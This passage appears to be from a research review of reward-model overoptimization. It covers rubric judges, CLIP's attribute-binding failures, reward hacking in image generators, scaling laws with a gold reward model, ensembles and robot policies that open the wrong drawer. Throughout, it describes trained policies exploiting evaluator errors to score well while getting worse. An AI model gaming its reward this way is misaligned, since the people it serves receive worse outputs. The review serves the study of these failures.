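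Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, found the same kind of overoptimization with Qwen3-8B. Every 20 steps, they graded its answers to difficult HealthBench questions with both the training judge and a stronger one. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. If the training judge had only been too generous by a constant amount, the two scores would have risen and fallen together.

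Their remedy is to ignore a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each step, so that the policy can't rely on any one of them. Ignoring half raised the stronger judge's average score late in training from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine and from 50.4% to 57.4% in science. The reward at each step is still a weighted sum, so the method reduces overoptimization without adding interactions between criteria. The result also shows that a policy can exploit a rubric for reasons unrelated to organic unities, such as a judge that is too lenient.

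### A rubric against a preference model

The whole-list judges in these studies still read a rubric. In *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, Xia, Xu and Shi (2026) compared summed criteria with a conventional reward model that had learned from preferences between complete responses. They trained Qwen3-4B on general chat prompts and measured its win rate on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, averaged over the last third of training. The untrained model scored 61.75, the version trained on summed criteria 67.41, and the version trained on the reward model 77.08.

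The comparison doesn't show how much of the large gap comes from adding the scores, because the reward model and the rubric judge were different networks with different training. A test based on overall preferences also favors a reward model that learned from such preferences. Xia and colleagues improved the rubric's result while still adding the scores. They sorted the criteria into five categories and scaled the scores so that each category had equal influence. This raised the result to 72.46, closing about half of the gap.

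They also found that scores on criteria about conciseness fell while the total rubric score rose, which fits the medical results. The policy was giving up conciseness, which had little weight, to gain on criteria with more. Adding the rubric reward to the reward model's score gave 78.12, slightly better than the reward model alone. Removing the overlap between the two before combining them gave 79.58. So the rubric contained some useful information that the reward model's score lacked, even though the reward model judged every response as a whole.

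## Image evaluators and unfamiliar pairings of objects and attributes

The medical studies could not show how a judge handles an unseen combination of advice, because nobody knows which combinations were in the judges' training data. This is easier to test with images. Researchers can generate thousands of images of colored shapes, leave every brown cube out of the training set, and then test how the model handles one.

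These tests matter because developers use image-text scorers as reward models for image generators. Many of these scorers build on CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021.

### How CLIP compares a picture with a caption

CLIP consists of two networks, called encoders. One turns a picture into a list of numbers, and the other turns a caption into a list of the same length. The score is the cosine similarity of the two lists:

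score = (p1 × c1 + p2 × c2 + … + pd × cd) / (length of p × length of c)

Here p is the picture's list of numbers, c is the caption's list, and a list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. CLIP trains on batches of pictures with their captions, and this training raises the score of each true pair relative to all the mismatched pairs in the batch.

Suppose a picture shows a red cube and a blue ball. Scoring captions for it correctly requires binding, which means matching each color to its object, not just detecting that both colors and both objects are present. If an encoder represents a caption by adding together one list of numbers for each word, "a red cube and a blue ball" and "a blue cube and a red ball" have identical lists and get identical scores. An encoder that ignores word order like this treats the caption as a "bag of words".

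A bag-of-words score is a sum of separate contributions from each word, apart from the division by length. The correct score needs an interaction that can reverse the sign of a word's contribution, because "red" improves the caption when it describes the cube and makes it worse when it describes the ball.

### Scores near chance in 2022

*When and Why Vision-Language Models Behave Like Bags-of-Words* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2022) introduced a test called ARO with more than 50,000 cases. In the attribute cases, a model chooses between two captions for a photograph, such as "the crouched cat and the open door" and "the open cat and the crouched door". CLIP chose correctly 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It did about as well on relations, such as a horse eating grass versus grass eating a horse.

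Some other models of the time did much better on attributes, with BLIP scoring 88% and X-VLM 87%. But BLIP was close to chance on relations involving verbs, and it gave an 81% probability to the grass eating the horse.

Standard tests had missed these failures because they measure retrieval, which means finding a picture's caption among thousands of others. Most models lost little accuracy when Yuksekgonul and colleagues shuffled the words in all the captions or, in a separate experiment, cut the pictures into nine pieces and rearranged them. If only one caption in a collection mentions a horse and grass, a model can find it from those words alone, even if it can't distinguish "the horse is eating the grass" from "the grass is eating the horse."

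The researchers argued that CLIP's training has the same weakness. A batch rarely contains two captions with the same words in different roles, so the model can get a low loss by treating each caption as a bag of words. Training on complete captions and pictures therefore did little to make the model learn the interaction.

To fix this, they added hard negatives, wrong examples that closely resemble the right one. They swapped words within the correct caption and put similar pictures in the same batch. Fine-tuning CLIP this way raised its score from 62% to 71% on attributes and from 63% to 81% on relations.

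### Binding inside the two encoders

CLIP's errors could arise because its encoders never record which attribute belongs to which object, or because that information is lost when the image and caption embeddings are compared. *CLIP Behaves Like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-Modally but Not Uni-Modally* (Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh, 2025) tested these two explanations using computer-generated scenes containing two colored shapes or two animals. Given the correct caption and one with the colors swapped, CLIP chose the correct one only 50% to 56% of the time, depending on the dataset.

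They then tested each encoder separately with linear probes. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts something from weighted sums of the numbers in a list, while the encoder stays fixed. Each probe predicted the color of one kind of object, such as the cube. On scenes with new combinations of two colored objects, the probes were right 95% to 99% of the time from the picture's list and at least 99% of the time from the caption's.

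As a control, the researchers trained encoders only to report which colors were present. Probes on these encoders scored 66% for pictures and 85% for captions, so a caption encoder can keep a lot of information about binding even when its training doesn't require it. This makes CLIP's near-perfect caption result less striking, but both of its encoders clearly did better than the controls.

In an invented example, a caption encoder and a picture encoder each produce a list of numbers. The first four numbers in each list record which colors and shapes are present. The caption encoder records which color goes with which shape in the fifth number, and the picture encoder records it in the sixth, so both lists contain the pairing but the score computed from them does not reflect it.

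| List | Red | Blue | Cube | Ball | Fifth | Sixth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picture of a red cube and a blue ball | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| "A red cube and a blue ball" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| "A blue cube and a red ball" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |

Multiplying the picture's numbers by a caption's and adding the results gives 4 for both captions. Every list has length √5, so both captions score 4/5 = 0.8. Moving the captions' fifth number to the sixth position changes the totals to 5 and 3, so the correct caption scores 1.0 and the wrong one 0.6.

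Koishigarina and colleagues propose a similar repair. They multiply the caption's list by a learned matrix before the comparison and leave both encoders unchanged. After training with color-swapped captions as hard negatives, the system chose the right caption for 94% to 97% of new scenes.

The improvement was smaller on real photographs. Accuracy on ARO's attribute questions rose from 63% to 69% when the training included hard negatives, but only to 64% without them. In the artificial scenes, the matrix worked nearly as well without hard negatives, probably because the ordinary captions already reuse the same few words in different pairings. These results fit the 2022 explanation, since a model seems to use binding only if its training includes comparisons that depend on it.

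The repair also lowered the system's accuracy at naming the main object in ImageNet photographs from 56% to 46%. There may be a more fundamental trade-off, because *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders* (Tran and Rossetto, 2025) cites a theoretical result that a single shared space can't perfectly represent more than one of four things: basic descriptions, attribute binding, spatial relations and negation. That result concerns perfect representation, so it doesn't rule out a scorer that handles all four reasonably well.

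### From familiar pairs to new ones

The main test of the matrix used new scenes made up of pairs that had appeared in training. For example, a brown cube next to a red cylinder might be new, but the training data would have included brown cubes next to other things. When Koishigarina and colleagues used an earlier dataset that keeps some pairs out of training, accuracy was 1.29%, compared with 94.3% when every pair appeared in training. Fine-tuning all of CLIP had given 0.25% in the earlier study. Guessing among a handful of captions would be far more accurate, so the scorers had probably learned to favor pairs from the training data.

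A scorer can therefore fail to learn binding at all, or learn it for familiar pairs but not extend it to new ones. Swapped captions and the matrix help with familiar pairs, so a developer who tested only familiar pairs would conclude that the problem was solved, even if the scorer still failed on new ones.

In *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization*, Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues (2025) studied new combinations on a much larger scale, with more than 5,000 training runs. They tested image classifiers, which name an object's attributes instead of scoring a caption. The six datasets included flat shapes, rendered cars and photographs of objects held by a robot arm. The researchers withheld about 40% of each dataset's images from training, chosen so that the models still saw every shape, size and color, but not certain combinations of them. An answer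 counted as correct only if every attribute was right.

Almost every model was close to perfect on new images of familiar combinations. The table gives the percentage accuracy on unfamiliar combinations for ResNet-18, a common network, and two modified versions.

| Dataset | Standard network | Separate first layers | Separate networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-RAVEN (simple drawn shapes) | 11.3 | 66.2 | 76.1 |
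| CLEVR (rendered solids) | 24.7 | 54.3 | 54.0 |
| Cars3D (rendered cars) | 33.9 | 43.9 | 46.7 |
| MPI3D (photographed objects) | 41.6 | 54.0 | 70.8 |

The difficulty depended on how much of the combination was new. Suppose the training images include small cubes, blue cubes and small blue balls, but no small blue cubes. On two of the datasets, most models handled this kind of new combination almost perfectly. They did much worse if the training images included no small cubes of any color.

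Some pairs of attributes were also harder than others. In a separate set of experiments, Camposampiero and colleagues held out combinations of two attributes at a time. Nearly every type of network had trouble with new combinations of shape and size, in all the datasets that had both. On dSprites, a dataset of flat shapes, most standard networks got 100% on familiar combinations and 0% on new ones. New combinations of an object's size and the color of the wall behind it were much easier. The researchers speculate that shape and size interact in producing the image. For example, both affect an object's outline, whereas the wall's color does not.

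The most effective remedy was a separate network for each attribute, but this made the system four to seven times as large. The researchers also designed a smaller system that gave each attribute its own first layer and shared the rest of the network. This added at most 16% to the size and raised accuracy by 23 percentage points on average. Pretraining on ImageNet photographs generally made results worse, and in a smaller experiment, training for up to 240 times as many steps didn't help.

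Separate processing worked best in this task. An object's color doesn't depend on its shape, so judging them separately loses no information. This result is consistent with the objection to scoring parts separately, because an evaluator could recognize the parts separately and still use a non-additive rule to score the combination.

Recognizing a new combination is also easier, in principle, than judging its value. Knowing what brown things and cubes look like is enough to label a brown cube, but the effect of taking two medicines together can't be worked out just from what each does alone. The classifiers often failed even when the right answer followed from the parts. However, they were fairly small networks trained on narrow sets of images, and larger models with more varied training could do better.

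### Harder examples and question-answering evaluators

Hard negatives are still the usual way to improve binding in CLIP. But *Cross-Modal Masked Compositional Concept Modeling for Enhancing Visio-Linguistic Compositionality* (Li, Huang and Tian, 2026) cites evidence that they can teach models superficial patterns and make them oversensitive to wording, so that the models misrank captions with the same meaning. One swapped caption in this literature mentions "a red moped on a helmet man". A model can learn to reject such a caption because it is odd, without checking the picture. ARO's test questions about open cats and crouched doors may have the same flaw.

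Li and colleagues train CLIP without swapped captions. They hide the words for attributes and relations and train the model to fill them in from the picture, and they hide parts of the picture and train it to reconstruct them from the caption. This raised CLIP's accuracy on ARO's relations from 58.7% to 73.1%, but on attributes only from 62.7% to 68.5%. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same pictures had already reached 66.2% on attributes, so the new method added only 2.3 points there.

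Another approach has a vision-language model answer questions about the picture. *Synthetic Curriculum Reinforces Compositional Text-to-Image Generation* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) uses this method to compute the reward for training image generators. A program writes yes-or-no questions about each object, number, attribute and relation in the prompt, and the reward is the average probability that the vision-language model assigns to "yes". For a red cube and a blue ball, the questions might be "Is there a cube?", "Is there a ball?", "Is the cube red?" and "Is the ball blue?" If the vision-language model answers perfectly, a correct picture scores 1 and a picture with the colors swapped scores 0.5.

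This reward adds up the scores for individual questions, but it can still detect whether an attribute belongs to the right object because a question like "Is the cube red?" covers both the color and the object. Training with it improved one image generator by an average of about 12% and another by about 8% across five tests of compositional prompts. The method works well because the prompt already specifies which relations matter, but it also depends on the vision-language model answering each question correctly, including questions about unfamiliar pairs.

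Dutta, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *TILT*, use a reward that is closer to measuring an interaction directly. Image generators often draw only one of two requested things. To counter this, the reward compares how likely the picture is given the full prompt with how likely it is given each part alone:

reward = log P(picture given full prompt) − average of log P(picture given one part)

A picture of an astronaut with no moon gets a lower reward because it fits "astronaut" better than "astronaut on the moon". The generator's probabilities measure this fit, so the method needs no separate reward model, but it inherits the generator's mistakes about how things go together.

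None of this work measured binding in the largest multimodal models of 2026, which may be considerably better at it than CLIP.

### Training image generators against the scorers

In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when training can push an image generator towards pictures that the evaluator overrates. The tests of CLIP and the classifiers had no such pressure. The researchers trained the generator Janus-Pro for about 3,000 steps with one of three rewards. The first, HPS, is a version of CLIP that its developers fine-tuned on human preferences between pictures. The second came from an object detector, which checks whether the requested objects are there, and the third from a vision-language model that judges whether the picture matches the prompt. Another run combined HPS with the detector.

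Each reward mostly improved the qualities it measured. Using HPS made pictures more colorful and raised their aesthetic scores, but they matched their prompts less well on measures of composition and meaning. With the detector or the matching model, the generator drew simpler scenes built around the requested objects, and aesthetic scores fell.

The researchers also tested the larger version of Janus-Pro on WISE, a set of prompts that require general knowledge. GPT-4o graded the pictures. The last row shows the results with an added reward for avoiding visible flaws.

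| Reward in training | Match with prompt | Realism | Aesthetic quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 0.434 | 0.547 | 0.553 |
| HPS | 0.416 | 0.475 | 0.653 |
| Object detector | 0.445 | 0.517 | 0.544 |
| HPS and detector | 0.478 | 0.570 | 0.676 |
| HPS, detector and flaw check | 0.478 | 0.647 | 0.588 |

Combining HPS with the detector beat using either one alone on all three measures. The pictures still had oversaturated colors and distorted objects, so Hong and colleagues call the combination a partial solution. The harm from training on a single reward also depended on the model and the test. For example, training the smaller version of Janus-Pro on HPS alone improved all three WISE scores.

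Only some of these failures concern combinations. One is the weaker match with the prompt under HPS, because a picture can contain attractive parts that don't form the requested scene. Another is a picture in which a human body had merged with a bear's head, since a detector that looks for a person and a bear separately might find both. Oversaturated colors, misshapen tennis rackets and duplicated limbs are better described as image artifacts, which an evaluator could miss even if it handled every pairing of objects and attributes correctly.

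To test how well the scorers detect such flaws, the researchers assembled 202 pairs of pictures, each with one clean and one flawed picture for the same prompt. HPS scored the clean picture higher in 53% of pairs, which is close to chance. The detector gave both pictures the same score in 143 pairs. ImageReward, another model trained on human preferences, did best among the existing scorers at 68%, counting ties as half. All of these scorers receive the whole picture.

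The flaw check in the table is a general vision-language model asked whether the picture contains unrealistic artifacts. The researchers refined the wording of the question automatically, using about 200 labeled pictures. The check scored 80% on the pairs, and adding it improved realism in every training setup. It corrects a weakness that people had already noticed, much like adding a missing criterion to a medical rubric.

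The experiment doesn't show how much of the damage came from unseen combinations, because the researchers didn't track which combinations appeared in the reward models' training data. Measuring that would require training a generator against a scorer whose training data is known to lack certain combinations, such as brown cubes.

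## Optimizing against a reward model when the true score is known

The medical and image studies had no true score, so they could not show exactly when training had started to make outputs worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this problem by treating a large reward model's score as the true score. Several later studies have copied their design.

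### A large reward model as the true judge

The judge, which the researchers called the gold model, was a reward model with 6 billion parameters from the InstructGPT project. The starting policy generated pairs of responses to a wide range of prompts, and the researchers used the gold model's scores to label the better response in each pair. They set aside 10% of the resulting 100,000 comparisons for testing and used the rest to train "proxy" reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized against a proxy and scored the resulting responses with the gold model. Every proxy gave one score to a complete response, so the experiment tested whole-outcome evaluators.

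The simplest way to optimize is best-of-n sampling, which leaves the policy unchanged. The policy writes n responses, and the one with the highest proxy score becomes the output. The KL distance from the starting policy follows from n:

KL distance = log n − (n − 1) / n

With natural logarithms, this is about 1.4 for ten candidates and 5.9 for 1,000. The researchers also used reinforcement learning, which changes the policy itself.

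With both methods, the gold score first rose and then fell as the researchers optimized harder. If d is the square root of the KL distance and the starting policy's gold score is 0, these curves fit the results:

best-of-n: gold score = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (α − β × log d)

A larger α makes the gold score rise faster at first, and a larger β makes it peak sooner. For example, if α is 1 and β is 0.2, the best-of-n curve peaks at d = 2.5, which takes about 1,400 candidates. The gold score is 1.25 at that point and falls as d increases further, even if the proxy score keeps rising.

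Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 candidates, and the formula then predicted the results for up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning covers much more KL distance than best-of-n for the same improvement, so a given distance doesn't mean the same amount of optimization in both methods.

Some newer methods train the policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model, but they still overoptimize. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula fits these methods too, with GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold score.

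### Larger models and more data

When Gao and colleagues kept the data fixed at 90,000 comparisons, larger proxies led to higher gold scores. In reinforcement learning, α was nearly the same for every proxy size, while β fell steadily as the proxies grew. Larger proxies therefore led to higher gold scores mostly because overoptimization reduced those scores less.

More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Collecting four times as many comparisons improved the gold score substantially, while training four times on the same comparisons made no difference.

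A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion because it started from a higher gold score, but both scores peaked at almost the same KL distance. A KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early. It didn't raise the score reached at any given distance, though the researchers warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

How much data does it take to optimize further? Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit. With M comparisons and a maximum KL distance of K, the best achievable gain is roughly proportional to:

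√(the smaller of log M and K)

Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million doubles log M, so it raises this limit by only about 41%. The formula also implies that developers should let the KL distance grow in line with log M. A smaller distance wastes some of the data, and a larger one risks overoptimization.

The test of the formula used a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the best gold scores. A curve based on log M did almost as well, at 99.0%, while curves based on √M or M fitted much worse. The exact form is therefore uncertain, but the returns from extra data clearly diminish.

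The theory assumes that the values of different responses are independent, so comparing two responses gives no information about a third. This is like an extreme case of organic unity, in which knowing the value of one whole doesn't help you estimate the value of a similar one. The assumption can't be strictly true of the experiment, because the proxies did well on prompts not in their training data.

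### The gold model's own mistakes

The gold score is "true" only by definition. One prompt in Gao's experiment was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" From ten candidates, a small proxy selected the correct answer, "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. From 100, it selected an answer about a tornado with winds full of sharp debris, and the gold score fell to −0.34. From 30,000, it selected an answer about a pothole. The gold model scored this answer at 0.55, higher than the sponge.

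The experiment therefore measures how far a proxy departs from the gold model. It doesn't measure how far either model departs from what people want, which Gao and colleagues acknowledge as their main limitation. With human judges, overoptimization could also come from mistakes in the judgments.

### Why unseen combinations are a likely source of errors

Gao and colleagues attribute the falling gold scores mainly to responses unlike those in the training data. In their example, longer answers are always better in the training data, so a proxy may keep rewarding extra length after it has stopped helping. They didn't test for interactions, so the experiment doesn't show whether unseen combinations caused any of the decline.

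Simple counting suggests that a reward model's training data could miss some combinations of components. If a response can include or omit each of n components, there are 2^n combinations. A set of 100,000 comparisons has at most 200,000 different responses, fewer than the 262,144 combinations of 18 components. Tripling the data would be enough to cover every combination of at most 19 components.

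The large number of combinations doesn't by itself prove that an evaluator will be wrong, though. An additive score for 30 components needs only 31 numbers, one for each component and one for the starting level. Including an interaction for every pair raises the total to 466. If value really depends only on single components and pairs, a modest amount of well-chosen data could determine the scores of all billion or so combinations. But the data may not show whether there are also interactions among three or more components.

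Suppose an AI travel assistant can put a museum, a boat trip and a mountain walk into a day's plan. Each is worth 1, and any two fit comfortably into the day. The training data covers every combination except all three.

| Activities in the plan | Evaluator 1 | Evaluator 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Any one | 1 | 1 |
| Any two | 2 | 2 |
| All three | 3 | −3 |

Evaluator 1 adds up the activities' scores. Evaluator 2 does the same but subtracts 6 if the plan includes all three, because the traveler would miss the last train home. Both fit the seven observed combinations perfectly, so testing on those combinations can't show which is right. Checking every pair of activities for interactions wouldn't help either, because no pair has one.

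A policy trained with Evaluator 1 will include all three activities. If that evaluator is wrong, the traveler gets a plan worth −3 instead of 2. A policy trained with Evaluator 2 will stop at two activities, and if that evaluator is wrong, the traveler loses only 1. Overrating an unseen combination tends to be more harmful than underrating it because the policy learns to produce combinations that are overrated.

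Real reward models can also agree on familiar outputs and disagree on new ones. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained 25 reward models for each of several tasks and model sizes, using the same task data but different random seeds. Their accuracies on held-out data were similar, with a standard deviation of 0.3 to 1.2 percentage points, depending on the task and model size. But when two models from different pretraining runs each chose the best of 16 responses, they disagreed more than half the time on both summaries and chatbot replies. The disagreements grew as training moved the policy away from its starting point. The study didn't separate the effect of unseen combinations from that of other unfamiliar features.

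### The selection effect

Optimization can favor overrated outputs even if a reward model overrates and underrates equally often. Suppose 1,000 candidates all have the same true value, and the errors in their scores are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The highest-scoring candidate is the one with the largest positive error, which is about 3.2 on average.

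In *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove that if the errors are no more prone to extremes than a normal distribution, the average error of the highest-scoring of K candidates is at most √(2 log K) standard deviations. This limit also applies when the candidates' true values differ.

| Number of candidates | Winner's average error when true values are equal | Upper limit |
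|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 3.7 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 4.3 |

This effect alone doesn't make outputs worse. Suppose the true values also vary, with a standard deviation of 1. The best-scoring of 1,000 candidates then scores about 4.6 above average, and half of that is true value and half is error. A perfect evaluator would have found a candidate with a true value 3.2 above average, but 2.3 is still a large improvement, and the improvement grows with more candidates. Gao and colleagues conclude from this that independent, normally distributed errors can't explain their results, because with such errors the gold score would never fall.

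The true score can fall during optimization if the reward model's errors are larger for unfamiliar outputs. Suppose a reward model scores 99% of a policy's responses perfectly, and their true values average 0 with a standard deviation of 1. The other 1% contain a combination missing from the training data. These responses all have a true value of −2, and the model's errors on them average 0 but have a standard deviation of 5.

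With ten candidates, the winner's average true value is about 1.5, because usually none of them contains the unfamiliar combination. With 100 candidates, it is about 1.8. With 1,000 candidates, about ten contain the unfamiliar combination, and one of them wins roughly 77% of the time. The winner's average true value then falls to about −0.8, which is worse than picking a response at random.

The true value rises and then falls, as in Gao's experiment, even though the reward model scores 99% of responses perfectly and isn't biased in favor of the rest. Errors about length, style or facts could produce the same curve, so its shape is not evidence of interactions.

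### Low average error and high regret

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove a related result about how much a small average error can guarantee. They measure a reward model's error as the average squared difference between its scores and the true values, on responses from the starting policy. Regret is the difference in true value between a good comparison policy and the output actually chosen. If ε² is the average squared error, then for best-of-n sampling there are cases in which the regret is at least about:

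√(n × ε²)

The result omits constants and logarithmic factors. It requires that true values lie within a fixed range, that ε is at most 1/4, and that n is not too small. It holds even when the starting policy often produces responses nearly as good as the comparison policy's. It describes the worst case, so many reward models with the same average error will do better.

For example, suppose a policy gives a terrible response once in 10,000 times. That response has a true value of 0, but the reward model scores it 1. Every other response is worth 0.9, and the reward model scores them all correctly, so its average squared error is only 0.0001. The terrible response has the highest score, so it is selected whenever it is among the candidates. This happens about 1% of the time with 100 candidates and 63% of the time with 10,000.

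Huang and colleagues also found the effect in practice when they used best-of-n sampling to answer school mathematics problems. Accuracy first improved and then fell as n increased. Their remedy replaces the KL penalty with one based on chi-squared divergence, which grows much faster as a rare response becomes more likely. For a policy that always gives the terrible response, the KL distance is log 10,000, or about 9.2, while the chi-squared divergence is about 5,000. With a suitable penalty, the method achieves the best guarantee possible for a given average error, up to a constant factor, and that guarantee doesn't weaken as the number of candidates grows. The guarantee still depends on how often the starting policy produces good responses, and the penalty can't be used to identify which unseen combinations are good.

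### Collecting new judgments

Researchers can get that information by asking judges about the optimized policy's outputs, then use the answers to retrain the reward model. In the travel example, one judgment on a plan with all three activities might be enough to correct Evaluator 1. The 2017 experiment with short clips already used feedback this way.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested optimization against a reward model over four rounds, using a gold model with 7 billion parameters to provide the true score. In each round, the latest policy answered 1,000 instructions twice, and the gold model compared each pair of answers. They then trained a new proxy reward model and optimized a policy with 410 million parameters against it. Most of the proxies had 70 million parameters.

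In the first round, the gold score dropped below its starting level once the KL distance passed about 200. By the fourth round, it stayed above that level even at large distances, provided that each round restarted from the original policy. Pooling the comparisons from all rounds worked best, partly because it provided more data. But methods that kept the amount of data constant also did much better than the first round, so it matters which outputs the judges see as well as how many.

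Even with new judgments, the improvement levelled off after three rounds, and a small amount of overoptimization remained after the fourth with every method. In each round, the proxy's scores matched the gold model's fairly well while the policy's outputs resembled the latest comparisons, but the mismatch grew again as the policy moved further away. This fits the counting argument, since judging one set of combinations leaves others unjudged that the next policy can produce, but Wolf and colleagues didn't track combinations either.

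Retraining the reward model also doesn't necessarily repair the policy. When each round started from the previous policy instead of the original one, policies that had overoptimized often failed to recover. In the variant with no resetting, the average gold score never rose above its starting level in the last two rounds.

That finding complicates an earlier prediction by Gao and colleagues. They calculated that dividing a training run of distance d into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, would raise the final gold score by:

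β × d × log k

The formula predicts that each extra round will gain less than the one before, as Wolf and colleagues found. But it assumes that each round continues from the previous round's policy, which was the least successful approach in the later study.

A cheaper alternative is to reweight the old comparisons. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) retrains the reward model during policy training, giving more weight to responses that the current policy has become more likely to produce. This improved results on summarization and chatbot tasks. Reweighting can increase a rare combination's influence on the reward model, but only if the comparisons include that combination.

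The experiments with repeated rounds also had an ideal judge, because the gold model is correct by definition, even on strange new outputs. People get tired and may misjudge an unfamiliar combination, and retraining would then teach the reward model their mistake. Human judgments are also expensive, so it would help to predict which outcomes training will make more common.

### Ensembles and their shared errors

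Developers can also train several reward models and be cautious when they disagree. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained groups of five on the same comparisons with different random seeds. They combined the five scores by taking the average, taking the lowest, or subtracting a penalty for disagreement from the average:

reward = average score − λ × variance of the scores

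In these experiments, 25% of the gold model's verdicts were reversed to imitate disagreement among human judges. In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 candidates, there was no overoptimization when the reward was the lowest score from any reward model, or when it included a penalty for disagreement between the models. Plain averaging did lead to overoptimization with the reversed verdicts, because one very high score can still raise an average. In reinforcement learning, the two cautious methods also needed a small KL penalty (β = 0.01) to prevent overoptimization. A single reward model needed a β of 0.2, which noticeably reduced performance.

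*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) describes these rules as rough versions of the same idea and derives them from a reward model that gives a range of possible scores instead of one number.

In the travel example, an ensemble containing both evaluators would work well. They score the full plan 3 and −3, so a policy trained on the lowest score would stop at two activities. But if all five members had learned to add up the activities, all five would score the plan 3. This could easily happen, since networks tend to learn simple or frequent patterns first.

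Eisenstein and colleagues found several shared errors of this kind, using human preference data. Ensembles did better than single reward models, especially when the members came from separate pretraining runs. But when the researchers trained a chatbot to be helpful, the share of its answers written as lists rose to about 50%, compared with about 8% in the preference data. Summaries became twice as long. Training for factual accuracy made summaries shorter and removed many of the numbers. The members of the ensembles all rewarded these changes, so disagreement among them did not reveal the errors.

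Adding more members has a limited effect if their errors are related. For J reward models whose errors each have variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, Afrin and Shihab give the variance of the average error as:

σ² × (1/J + ρ × (J − 1)/J)

If the correlation ρ between reward models' errors is 0.5, averaging five models' scores reduces the error variance to 60% of a single model's, and no number of models can bring it below 50%. The scores alone also can't reveal an error that all the models share, because if every model overrates a response by 2 points, the scores are the same as if the response were really 2 points better. Finding the error takes outside evidence, such as a new judgment or an exact check.

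Being cautious when reward models disagree can also lead a policy to avoid a new combination that is better than its parts. Suppose five reward models were trained without examples of a visitor in front of a painting, and they score that outcome 10, 6, 2, 0 and −5. A cautious policy that goes by the lowest score, −5, would keep the visitor and the painting apart, even if the true value is 10.

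## Robots that open the wrong drawer

A robot told to open the middle drawer of a cabinet can fail by fumbling and opening nothing, or by opening the drawer above. In *CRITICHACK*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained robot policies against two recent reward models. The policies fumbled less and opened the middle drawer more often, but they also opened the wrong drawer more often.

Both reward models score the attempt as a whole, but they misjudge the combination of action and instruction. Pulling a drawer open is right only if the instruction names that drawer. CLIP had a similar problem with binding, but here the researchers also measured what happened when a policy trained on the scores.

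### Two reward models for robots

Robometer is built on a vision-language model with 4 billion parameters. It takes an instruction and eight frames of video, and estimates the robot's progress and the probability that the task is complete. According to the *Robometer* paper, the training data included more than a million recorded attempts and demonstrations. Some training examples paired videos of two different tasks with the instruction for one of them, and the model was trained to prefer the matching video and assign zero progress to the other.

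RoboReward-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, scores a complete video from 1 to 5. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) had few videos of failures, so they created some by changing the instructions paired with successful videos. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot became a failed attempt to clean the pot. Their scoring guide lists handling the wrong object as an example of what deserves a 1.

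Lee and colleagues also tested whether accuracy on held-out videos predicts how well a reward model works in training. In simulation, the correlation between accuracy and the trained policy's performance was 0.83. On a real robot, training with RoboReward-8B raised success at opening a drawer from 10% to 80%, compared with 90% when a person provided the rewards. They concluded that developers can use held-out accuracy to judge how useful a reward model will be for training.

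Robometer's developers found that the smaller version of RoboReward often gave its top score to a robot that had picked up the wrong object. Training with that version raised success on one task from 20% to 55%, while training with Robometer raised it to 85%.

### More successes and more wrong drawers

Luo and colleagues simulated a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. An attempt succeeded if the middle drawer ended at least 54 millimeters open. It was a wrong-object failure if the middle drawer didn't open that far and the upper drawer opened more than 20 millimeters further. The simulator recorded these movements, but the reward models received only the instruction and camera images.

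The starting policy had learned from demonstrations. In each training run it made 5,040 attempts, and the reward was Robometer's estimate of the probability of success. As a control, the researchers repeated the training using the simulator's measurement of how far the middle drawer had opened as the reward. They tested every policy on the same 512 simulated trials.

| Reward in training | Change in success (points) | Change in wrong-object failures (points) |
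|---|---|---|
| Simulator's measurement | +13.9 | +1.6 |
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |

The starting policy succeeded in 17.2% of trials and had wrong-object failures in 14.1%. The rate of wrong-object failures was 9.2 percentage points higher after Robometer training than in the control (95% interval 5.4 to 13.0). The task, starting policy and training method were the same, so the difference came from the reward.

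The pattern also appeared with another drawer layout and starting policy, though wrong-object failures rose less, by 3.8 points. Across five runs, among trials that had failed in other ways before training, 302 became successes after training and 189 became wrong-object failures.

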